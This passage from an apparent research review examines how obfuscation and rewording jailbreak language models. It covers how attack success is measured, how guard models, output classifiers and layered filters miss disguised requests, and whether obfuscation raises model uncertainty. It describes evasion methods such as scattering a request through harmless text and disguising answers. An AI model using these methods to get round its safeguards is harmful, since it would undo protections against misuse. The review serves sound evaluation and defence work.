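If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.05$, at least one of 20 attempts succeeds 64% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests are easier to get answered than others, so the actual gain from repeated attempts is usually smaller, but it can still make a weak method look strong.

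*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) found that GPT-4o and other leading models of the time often answered harmful requests that asked how people did something in the past. Future-tense versions worked less well, perhaps because models treat questions about history as more innocent than questions about what someone might do. The study allowed up to 20 rewordings of each request, so its success rates can't be compared with those for verse, which come from giving each model each poem once.

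The number of attempts behind a success rate is sometimes harder to spot. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote harmful requests in 11 emotional or social styles, such as fearful, polite and threatening, and tested 16 models. On one set of 200 requests, the models gave unethical answers an average of 10% of the time with the original wording and 36% of the time after a language model had rewritten the requests. But when Panda and Rai reported each style separately, success rates on the same set ranged from only 2% for a passive-aggressive tone to 14% for a curious one.

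The figures are consistent only if the 36% counts a request as answered when any of the 11 styles worked, because an average over the styles couldn't be higher than the rate for the best one. Panda and Rai also describe their result as showing that at least one style can get past a model's refusal. On that reading, most of the rise comes from having 11 chances. The average for a single style was about 7%, slightly below the rate for the original wording, though fearful, curious and compassionate requests succeeded several times as often as hostile ones.

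The same effect appears when researchers combine the results of different methods. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 jailbreaks on 313 harmful requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for usefulness. On GPT-4o, only two methods averaged above 0.5, and the best averaged 0.74. Taking the highest-scoring method for each request raised the average to 0.95. The equivalent average on GPT-3.5 Turbo was 0.99.

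Counting the best of many attempts is a reasonable way to measure what a persistent attacker could achieve, provided the attacker can tell a good answer from a bad one. It shows how much a particular kind of rewording weakens refusal only if the plain request gets the same number of attempts, because a model that samples its answers will sometimes answer a plain request it usually refuses.

### What counts as success

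The simplest way to score an attack is to search the answer for phrases like "I can't help" and count everything else as a success. Under this rule, the tomato sauce recipe and an empty output would both count as successful attacks. When Maddula ran a sixth model, GPT-OSS 20B, unsuitable settings produced 490 blank answers, including all 300 answers to encoded text. Maddula reported that model separately, but a search for refusals would have counted all 300 as successful attacks.

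Souly and colleagues looked into this problem after failing to reproduce a published result. An earlier study had reported 43% success against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When they repeated the attack and read the complete answers, they found them mostly empty or incoherent. They then designed a score that requires useful content:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

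A language model judges whether the answer is a refusal (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 0 to 1. Suppose someone asks how to bake bread and the model being tested replies, "Mix the ingredients and put them in the oven." If this gets 0.25 for being specific and 0.75 for being convincing, the score is the average, 0.5. A refusal would score 0, and so would a fluent answer that is neither specific nor convincing.

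To compare scoring methods, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers, also from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases gave scores 0.48 too high on average. Several prompts that asked a language model to judge the answer gave scores 0.15 to 0.35 too high. The StrongREJECT score and HarmBench, a classifier trained for the task, were both within about 0.01 of the human average. OpenAI's moderation tool gave scores 0.16 too low.

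Such errors can inflate some attacks' scores more than others, changing which attacks look strongest. Souly and colleagues compared human and automated rankings of jailbreaks used against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rank correlation runs from −1 for exactly reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. The StrongREJECT score had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking. The search for refusal phrases had a correlation of −0.39, so it tended to favour attacks that people found less useful.

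Xie and colleagues found a similar weakness using a different definition of success. They compared automated labels with human ones by Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0% when two labellers agree only as often as they would by chance and 100% when they always agree. Keyword matching scored 37%. A 7-billion-parameter model they trained on human labels scored 81%, slightly better than GPT-4o without such training. Because they wanted to measure refusal, they labelled nonsense as refusal, so a nonsense answer makes a model look safe in SORRY-Bench but would count as a successful attack in a study that searches for refusal phrases.

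Two studies of the same attack can score identical answers differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared scoring methods against human judgement, using the same underlying language model for every method that needs one so that a better judge model could not account for the differences. JADES, a different system from JADE, did best overall, and HarmBench and StrongREJECT also did well. Researchers still usually validate their own scoring method on their own data, which makes success rates from different papers difficult to compare. For example, the 43% for verse and the 36% for emotional styles come from different judges applying different definitions to different requests.

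### How useful the answers are

An attack can get past refusal and still yield a poor answer. Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks themselves damage a model's abilities. A low score on harmful requests can't show this in an ordinary chat model, because the model may be either unwilling or unable to answer, so they ran two experiments. In the first, they sent all the harmful requests, with jailbreaks applied, to Dolphin, a model trained to stop refusing. Since Dolphin was willing to answer, any difference between jailbreaks had to come from their effect on its ability. In the second, they applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4o.

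In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best stopped ordinary models from refusing also tended to produce the worst answers. Souly and colleagues noticed this particularly with unusual encodings. When a request is hard to read, the model has to work out what it says and may get part of it wrong. The most effective attacks in the study were exceptions. They used a second language model to reword the request in readable prose, and the answers kept much of their quality.

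*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) turned this loss into a number. The researchers took questions with known answers, including school mathematics problems, and instructed Llama 3.1 70B to refuse them. They then used jailbreaks to get past the refusal and checked the answers. If $U_{\text{base}}$ is the share of questions that the model answers correctly before it receives the instruction to refuse, and $U_{\text{jail}}$ is the share of correct answers among successful jailbreaks, then

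$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{U_{\text{base}}-U_{\text{jail}}}{U_{\text{base}}}.$$

A model that normally solves 80% of the problems but only 60% when jailbroken has a jailbreak tax of 25%. $U_{\text{jail}}$ is calculated only from successful jailbreaks, so an attack that rarely works can still have a low tax. Using math problems also means that no judge has to decide whether dangerous instructions would work.

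A high tax offers some protection, because an attacker who gets an answer will often get a bad one. Recent evidence suggests that this protection weakens as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured the tax for 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to the more capable Opus 4.6, and found that it was smaller for more capable models. When Opus 4.6 was allowed the most reasoning before answering, nearly all the attacks left its performance almost intact.

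The researchers used harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones and tested only one developer's models, though they expect the trend to hold for others. They also used simple versions of the jailbreaks that weren't tuned to preserve answer quality. Their results concern what happens after a jailbreak succeeds, so they don't show that Opus 4.6 is easier to jailbreak than Haiku 4.5. But they make it unsafe to assume that an obfuscated request will get a useless answer, and the researchers advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making answers worse when arguing that a frontier model is safe.

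## Does obfuscation get past the separate filters around a model?

Most of the studies so far sent requests straight to a model and checked whether it answered. Many commercial services also run guard models and other filters around the main model. Obfuscation often gets past a single filter, but experts have needed many hours to get detailed answers reliably from the best-defended systems.

### What an obfuscated request has to survive

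In a system with a full set of filters, a program first normalises the prompt by turning look-alike characters back into ordinary letters, removing invisible characters and decoding any encoding it recognises. An input classifier then labels the prompt as harmful or harmless. If the prompt passes, the model answers or refuses, and an output classifier checks the answer, sometimes while the model is still generating it.

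Surface distortion works only if it survives normalisation and the model can still read it. "H0w d0 1 b4k3 br34d?" would probably fail, because a short table of substitutions restores the letters. Fluent rewording has no altered letters to restore, but it has to mislead both the input classifier and the model about what the request means. An output classifier may still catch the answer, because a model that understands an oddly worded question about bread will usually reply with an ordinary recipe, which is recognisable however the question was worded. To get past the output classifier, an attacker has to disguise the answer as well.

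Normalisation takes little computation, but it only reverses tricks the developer thought of. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish, tested a program that undoes look-alike letters, odd spacing and digits used as letters. Replacing letters with digits lowered the classifier's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 0.496 to 0.415. Normalising the text first raised it to 0.471. The same researchers wrote both the distortions and the program that reversed them, and *Baszta* notes that the test doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapts.

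### The capability gap

Filters process every message, so developers tend to make them small, and a small filter may be unable to read something the main model can. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if the attacker communicates with it in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. Maddula's results suggest this could be common, since encoded requests mostly confused models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and many guard models are about that size.

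Small filters also miss attacks in plain text. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) compared filters on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material the model will process. Six judges, most of them large models such as GPT-6 Astra, detected 95% to 98% of the injections and flagged almost no harmless text. Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta, detected 30% and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless text. The gap was narrower on phishing, where Llama Guard detected 52% and the judges detected 61% to 81%. Decoding can't explain these differences because the attacks were in plain text. Training might, since Meta designed Llama Guard mainly to recognise harmful content.

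A filter that works from the main model's own activations can't be worse than the model at reading obfuscated text. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, such filters scored an AUROC of 0.999 on plain text but only about 0.60 on ciphers that the model couldn't read. An attacker gains nothing from a request that the model can't read, so the low score on ciphers matters less than it seems to.

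An output classifier also avoids much of the gap, as long as the model answers in plain language. If the model replies in the same cipher as the prompt, the classifier must be able to read that cipher.

### Guard models and paraphrase

Fluent rewording can change a guard model's verdict even when there is nothing to decode. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, gave six open guard models a set of chatbot answers, each with several paraphrases. A guard model scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the dividing line. The table shows how often at least one paraphrase landed on the other side of the line from the original answer:

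| Guard model | Original scored 0–0.25 | Original scored 0.25–0.75 | Original scored 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.5% |

For 36% to 75% of the answers that a guard model confidently called unsafe, at least one paraphrase passed as safe. Round values like 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that this group of answers was small, so the exact rates are uncertain. The method also gives each answer several chances to flip. Pinneri and Louizos used the same 4-billion-parameter model to write the paraphrases and to check that they kept the meaning, so some flips may reflect real changes in content. They also paraphrased answers rather than attack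 prompts.

They then trained the guard models to give every paraphrase of an answer the same score. This cut Llama Guard 3 8B's flip rate, averaged over the three groups, from 45% to 25%. On styles absent from the training, such as legalese and pirate talk, flips among its confidently unsafe answers fell from 58% to 37%, but flips among its confidently safe answers rose from 6% to 10%. For Granite Guardian 8B, flips among confidently safe answers rose from 19% to 27%. A service using these models would miss harmful text in an unfamiliar style less often but would block harmless text more often.

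### Confidence and mistakes

If a guard model's confidence fell whenever it was wrong, a service could send the doubtful cases for a closer check. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Researchers usually measure the departure from this by expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort $N$ predictions into $M$ groups $B_m$ by confidence, and average the gap between accuracy and confidence:

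$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Suppose a guard model makes 60 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and makes 40 at 70% confidence and gets 65% right. Its ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05$, or 11%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 sets of prompts and answers. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%. On one of the prompt sets, WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, although their ECEs ranged from 19.7% to 28.6%. A service that rechecked only low-confidence cases would have missed many of the models' errors.

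On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% but had an ECE of 34.9%. That F1 means at most about 13% of the labels were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong labels. Most of the 34.9% must therefore have come from underconfidence, where WildGuard was right more often than its confidence implied. Its confidence was low on many jailbreaks that it had labelled correctly, so low confidence alone wouldn't have singled out the mistakes.

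Temperature scaling, the standard repair, doesn't help with this. It divides the scores behind a model's probabilities by a constant, which makes extreme probabilities milder. With only two labels, it leaves all predictions in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC for finding errors stays the same. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, it only lowered WildGuard's average ECE on prompts from 14.4% to 14.0%.

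Changing what the guard model learns seems to help more. Most guard models predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe", after reading the text. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, found that such models could reverse their verdict when the phrase "credit card details" moved to another place in a sentence. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of the text $x$ and estimates how well each label would predict them:

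$$s(x) = \ln p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \ln p(x \mid \text{safe}).$$

A positive score means "unsafe" explains the text better. If both labels are equally common, a score of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability that the text is unsafe. LLaDA-Guard had an ECE of 8.8%, compared with 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, a recent conventional guard model. LLaDA-Guard also made fewer confident mistakes.

Poor calibration can also make a filter refer too many cases to a person or a larger model. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a small guard model that decided a case only if its confidence passed a threshold, and referred the rest. Without training for calibration, the model would have referred most cases.

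### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published unusually detailed results from filters built for a working service. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of plain-language rules, called a "constitution", about what to permit and block, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They translated and paraphrased the examples and added known jailbreak techniques so that the classifiers would learn to recognise harmful content in other forms. They also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate gets too high.

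The main aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of harmful requests in a field. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for one and offered rewards of up to $15,000. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

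That prototype refused too many legitimate requests. A later version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further testing that exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for input and output. Some attackers scattered a request through harmless-looking text, so the input classifier had no complete request to detect. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt, which the output classifier never received. The disguises made the answers worse. Two attacks that combined both methods cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Because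 of this difference, the researchers worried that attackers could find disguises that reduced accuracy even less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. To save money, they then put a cheap classifier in front of it and sent only suspicious exchanges on to the expensive one. In the final version, the cheap classifier reads the main model's activations. The table counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

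| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The reduction in compute is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the exchange classifier's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 1.75 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is weak evidence that the final version is better. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between rounds. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable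 effort and automated tools.

### One answer or reliable answers

A disguise that works once is far from a universal jailbreak. Suppose it gets past the whole system half the time, independently for each attempt. The chance of getting eight questions all answered on the first try is $0.5^8$, or 0.4%. With up to ten tries per question, the chance of getting all eight answered rises to $(1-0.5^{10})^8$, or 99%. But retrying takes time, and a service may ban users who keep triggering its filters. How much effort an attack requires is therefore more informative than whether one exists.

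The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025. In two tests six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one system with a publicly known method, and more than seven hours to devise a new attack on another. Both tests were for biological misuse, which developers defend against most heavily. A speaker in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* described a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The Institute attributes such differences mainly to how much developers invest in safeguards. Across the models it compared, general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks.

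Defences were still uneven in 2026. In February, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. The Institute later needed six hours to find one for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the Institute couldn't verify the final version.

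*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated the cost of reliably breaking four leading models and found that it varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. But Penligent, a security vendor, reports second-hand from OpenAI's documentation that the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI says it blocked the specific attacks before release and the testers may have used different methods.

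### Why the layers' miss rates seldom multiply

If filters miss attacks independently, the share that gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% if their misses were independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the same idea as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. Misses are seldom independent, though, because some attacks are hard for every filter to catch.

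Suppose that 90% of attacks are easy and each filter misses 1% of them, while 10% are hard and each filter misses 91%. Each filter then misses 10% overall. Even if two filters err independently within each group, together they miss

$$0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.91^2 = 0.083,$$

or 8.3% of attacks, instead of the 1% that multiplication predicts. Obfuscation can create hard cases of this kind. An encoding that one small guard model can't decode will probably defeat another of the same size, and two classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to have overlapping blind spots.

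Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such overlap on 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a company's database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. Independent errors would have left 1.1% that both missed, but the actual figure was 5.2%. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% on its own, and the rules and one judge together missed 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%. Yang expresses the overlap as an equivalent number of independent layers,

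$$n = \frac{\ln P}{\ln g},$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. By this measure the two judges were worth 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth 2.1.

Combining different kinds of filter therefore helps more than adding another of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues found the same for jailbreaks. Their activation-based classifier and a separate language-model classifier had less correlated scores than two language-model classifiers did, and the mixed pair stopped more attacks.

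Nobody was trying to defeat the filters in Yang's test, however. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection covering areas they weren't written for. Two layers that fail independently on ordinary data may still fail together when someone searches for an input that gets past both.

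## Does obfuscation make a model more uncertain?

Guard models classify text as harmful or harmless. An uncertainty alarm would instead use the probabilities behind the main model's answer, so it can work only if obfuscation changes those probabilities in a recognisable way. In an early test, Steindl and colleagues found that obfuscated requests produced two to four times as much predictive entropy as plain ones. But their measure also rises with the length of the answer, and they compared requests the model refused with requests it usually answered. Either could account for much of the increase.

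### Three requests to Llama 2

Steindl and colleagues started with three plainly worded harmful requests, about a weapon, fake news and a racist website, all of which Llama 2 refused. They used the grammar rules from JADE to make each request more complicated until the model was unlikely to refuse it. They then had the larger Llama 2 model shorten and simplify the obfuscated versions, which brought the wording close to the original.

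They gave all nine prompts to the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, sampling 25 answers of up to 600 tokens each time. The table shows the mean predictive entropy in nats, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

| Request | Model | Plain | Obfuscated | Simplified | Obfuscated ÷ plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 7B | 144.3 ± 54.7 | 310.8 ± 32.7 | 181.6 ± 59.5 | 2.2 |
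| Weapon | 70B | 90.2 ± 33.9 | 246.7 ± 36.1 | 93.3 ± 21.9 | 2.7 |
| Fake news | 7B | 164.0 ± 45.0 | 338.6 ± 33.4 | 212.8 ± 43.1 | 2.1 |
| Fake news | 70B | 95.3 ± 39.2 | 261.3 ± 28.8 | 121.4 ± 28.2 | 2.7 |
| Racist website | 7B | 118.5 ± 47.5 | 389.5 ± 58.9 | 145.5 ± 35.6 | 3.3 |
| Racist website | 70B | 79.0 ± 22.6 | 287.3 ± 28.4 | 131.6 ± 23.0 | 3.6 |

Entropy rose under obfuscation in all six rows. After simplification it fell, but remained 3% to 67% higher than for the plain request. Chance variation between answers is unlikely to explain the rise, because the plain and obfuscated means are more than two standard deviations apart in every row.

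The 70B model had lower entropy than the 7B model on every prompt, but its entropy rose by a larger factor. Steindl and colleagues suggest that the larger model fits its training data more closely, so an unusual prompt affects it more. That explanation depends on measuring the increase as a ratio. In nats, the increase was smaller for the 70B model on all three requests (for example, 208 against 271 for the racist website).

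The three obfuscated prompts share most of their wording, so they come closer to one test of rewording than to three.

### Longer answers have more entropy

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the entropy at a single position can't exceed $\ln 32{,}000$, or 10.4 nats. Values between 79 and 390 must therefore be totals over whole answers, uncorrected for length.

The paper doesn't give the lengths of the answers. Suppose that the 7B model's refusals of the fake-news request averaged 200 tokens and its answers to the obfuscated version reached the 600-token limit. The entropy per token would then be 0.82 (164 ÷ 200) for the plain request and 0.56 (339 ÷ 600) for the obfuscated one, so the model would have been more certain of each token, on average, under attack.

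In general, the order reverses when length grows by a larger factor than total entropy. Writing $L$ for the average length, and using $p$ for plain and $o$ for obfuscated,

$$\frac{PE_o}{L_o} < \frac{PE_p}{L_p} \quad\text{whenever}\quad \frac{L_o}{L_p} > \frac{PE_o}{PE_p}.$$

Assuming all the obfuscated answers reached 600 tokens, the fake-news result for the 7B model would reverse if its refusals averaged less than about 290 tokens. The racist-website result for the 70B model would reverse only if its refusals averaged less than about 165 tokens.

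Rubenbauer and colleagues, including Steindl, later recorded the lengths of Llama 2 7B's answers to other requests. Its refusals had a median length of 209.5 tokens, and its answers under attack had a median of 250, apparently the maximum the researchers allowed. So 200 tokens is a reasonable guess for a refusal. With the same assumed lengths, the 7B model's entropy per token would fall from 0.72 to 0.52 on the weapon request but rise from 0.59 to 0.65 on the racist website request. Length could therefore explain the whole increase on two of that model's three requests, but not on the racist website request.

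The standard deviations also suggest a difference in length. They are 27% to 41% of the mean for plain requests but only 10% to 15% for obfuscated ones. This pattern would arise if refusals varied in length while most answers to obfuscated requests reached the same length limit.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) explains that a larger study wouldn't remove this problem, because something that affects both the uncertainty score and the label it is meant to predict pushes AUROC consistently in one direction instead of just adding noise. Length affects both here, since a longer text has more total entropy and is more likely to be a full answer rather than a refusal. Rubenbauer and colleagues corrected for length and still found higher scores under attack in six of eight models.

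### Refusals are stock phrases

Entropy per token still wouldn't give a fair comparison, because a model tends to refuse in the same few words each time. If it refuses the plain request but answers the obfuscated one, the difference in entropy may come from the kind of response rather than the wording of the prompt.

Suppose that a model's refusals always average 0.1 nats per token and its answers always average 0.5, however someone words the request. If the model refuses 95% of plain requests and 10% of obfuscated ones, the two averages are

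$$0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.12 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.10 \times 0.1 + 0.90 \times 0.5 = 0.46.$$

Entropy per token nearly quadruples, although the model is no less certain of its refusals or its answers. The drop after simplification could also come from a change in how often the model refuses, since a model that recognises the simplified request will go back to its stock refusal.

Rubenbauer and colleagues included harmless requests, which provide a baseline for judging the size of this effect. Their score is a weighted average of surprisal over the first ten tokens of the response, with more weight on tokens that matter more to the meaning. Llama 2 7B scored 0.01 when refusing plain harmful requests, 0.14 when answering harmless ones and 0.42 under attack. The attack score is about 40 times the refusal score but only three times the harmless one.

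Another of their models, Falcon3 7B, refused every attack, so its refusals with and without an attack can be compared. Its score rose from 0.02 for plain harmful requests to 0.09 under attack. This suggests that an attack can make a model less certain even when the outcome stays the same. But 0.09 was below Falcon3's score of 0.21 for harmless requests. The attack also combined distorted text with role-play and instructions not to refuse, so obfuscation may not have caused the rise.

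### A comparison that would settle the question

A fair test needs harmful and harmless requests, each in a plain and an obfuscated version. Let $U$ be the average uncertainty per token, with $h$ for harmful and $b$ for benign. The increase that is specific to harmful requests is

$$(U_{ho} - U_{hp}) - (U_{bo} - U_{bp}).$$

Suppose obfuscation raises uncertainty from 0.4 to 0.7 for harmful requests and from 0.4 to 0.6 for harmless ones. Then 0.2 of the 0.3 increase comes from the odd wording, and only 0.1 is related to harm. An alarm set at 0.5 would flag an ornately worded question about baking bread as well as an attack. Steindl and colleagues tested no harmless requests, so we can't separate the two effects using their results.

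Each of the four groups also has to be split into refusals and answers, so that stock refusals aren't compared with instructions. Comprehension failures need their own category, as in the scheme Maddula used.

Plain harmful requests that the model answers are the hardest examples to collect, because a well-trained model answers few, and those few are probably unusual. Researchers could sample the same request many times and compare the occasional answer with the refusals. They could also suppress refusal inside the model, as Arditi and colleagues did, and collect answers to the plain and obfuscated versions of every request, though the altered model's probabilities might differ from the original's.

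Harmless requests in an attacker's wording matter because detectors often react to the wording. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), researchers trained a detector on plain harmful requests, then placed harmless but risky-sounding prompts inside a jailbreak template. The detector flagged 78% of them. After the researchers added such prompts to the training data as harmless examples, it flagged none and still caught every harmful request. That detector did not use entropy, but an entropy threshold could make the same mistake.

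*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment close to this design, but it studies harm recognition and refusal rather than uncertainty. The researchers put harmful requests and harmless counterparts into the same four role-play settings, keeping the topic and answer format constant. Good counterparts were hard to write. In one pair, the supposedly harmless request was still harmful, and another pair was malformed. Leaving out both pairs changed no result by more than 0.81 percentage points, but nobody had independently checked the remaining pairs.

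### Rewording harmless questions

Researchers have studied the effect of wording for longer with harmless questions than with harmful ones. In an example from *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), changing "devoted" to "dedicated" in a correct answer raised its probability from 0.04 to 0.94, which lowers its surprisal from 3.22 nats to 0.06. The two words mean nearly the same thing, so most of the original surprisal came from the wording rather than from the model not knowing the answer.

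*Just rephrase it!* (2024) measures a model's confidence by how consistently it answers a reworded question. The researchers rephrased a multiple-choice question ten times, took the model's likeliest answer to each version, and calculated the share that matched the most common answer. If seven of the ten versions lead to option B, confidence in B is 70%. The method doesn't sample answers, so any disagreement comes from the wording. *Graph-based Confidence Calibration for Large Language Models* (2024) also uses rephrasings, spreading its samples over several of them on the grounds that a question's syntax adds variance to the answers. Neither method was designed to test whether complicated wording makes a model less certain than simple wording.

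*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares questions in their normal form with fully reworded versions. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, using a cutoff chosen so that the set contains the right answer a fixed share of the time, here 90%. With a standard uncertainty score, the sets contained the right answer for 90.4%, 89.8% and 89.4% of normal questions in three collections, and for 99.0%, 89.9% and 99.2% of the reworded ones.

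Harmless rewording made almost no difference in one collection, but in the other two it shifted the scores enough that the cutoff no longer fitted, so the effect depends on the kind of question. Overshooting the target would be consistent with a model that spreads its probability more evenly over the options, which would let more of them into the set, but the percentages alone don't establish that cause.

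Harmless rewording can also make a model refuse. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 prompts from collections of harmless requests that sound risky. Llama 2 7B refused 59.1% of the resulting prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B refused 1.9%. The researchers chose borderline prompts and added a safety instruction to each, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. Still, Steindl and colleagues tested a model of the same size as Llama 2 7B, so a harmless control group for their study might have contained many refusals too.

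Anonto and colleagues also compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. They combined differences in the model's representation of the words, in token probabilities and in perplexity into a "confusion" score. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts (4.65% and 4.66%), but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals passed the threshold for severe confusion, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. Mistral wasn't necessarily less sure of its decisions, because the score increases with the differences between refused and accepted prompts, and those differences could also be the reason the model refused some and accepted others. The perplexity component is based on the text of the prompt, not the answer.

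### Refusals that change between samples

A more direct way to see whether a model is unsure about refusing is to ask it the same thing repeatedly. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 plainly worded harmful requests, 20 times each. He used five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens. At 0 the model always picks the likeliest one, and at 1 it follows its own probabilities. A language model then labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests for which the label changed at least once:

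| Model | Five samples at temperature 0 | Five samples at temperature 1 | All 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Some of these changes come from the measurement. Labels should never change at temperature 0, but small rounding differences in the computer's processors can alter the answer. The judge was also inconsistent. For Qwen 2.5, at least nine of the 81 changes at temperature 0 occurred even though all five responses were identical. Using three labels instead of two also adds changes. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals.

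The remaining instability is concentrated in a few subjects. In a closer analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, requests about copyrighted material were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm were almost perfectly stable. One request for copyrighted content, repeated 20 times, produced two refusals, 11 partial answers and seven cases of full compliance. The entropy of those responses is 0.93 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three outcomes. For most requests, Llama gave the same kind of response all 20 times, so the entropy was zero.

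Larsen also found that requests with obviously harmful keywords were slightly more stable, and that requests several sentences long were slightly less stable. Obfuscation often removes such keywords and lengthens the prompt, so these results fit the idea that obfuscation makes refusal less certain. But the correlations were weak (0.18 and −0.21), Larsen calls the analysis exploratory, and he did not test obfuscated requests.

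Instability also means that one response may not be enough to classify a request. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single sample matched the majority label from all 20 samples in 92.5% of cases. A study that sorted requests into refused and answered using one sample each would put about one in 13 in the wrong group, and more if obfuscation makes refusals less stable.

### Whether models hesitate over harmful answers

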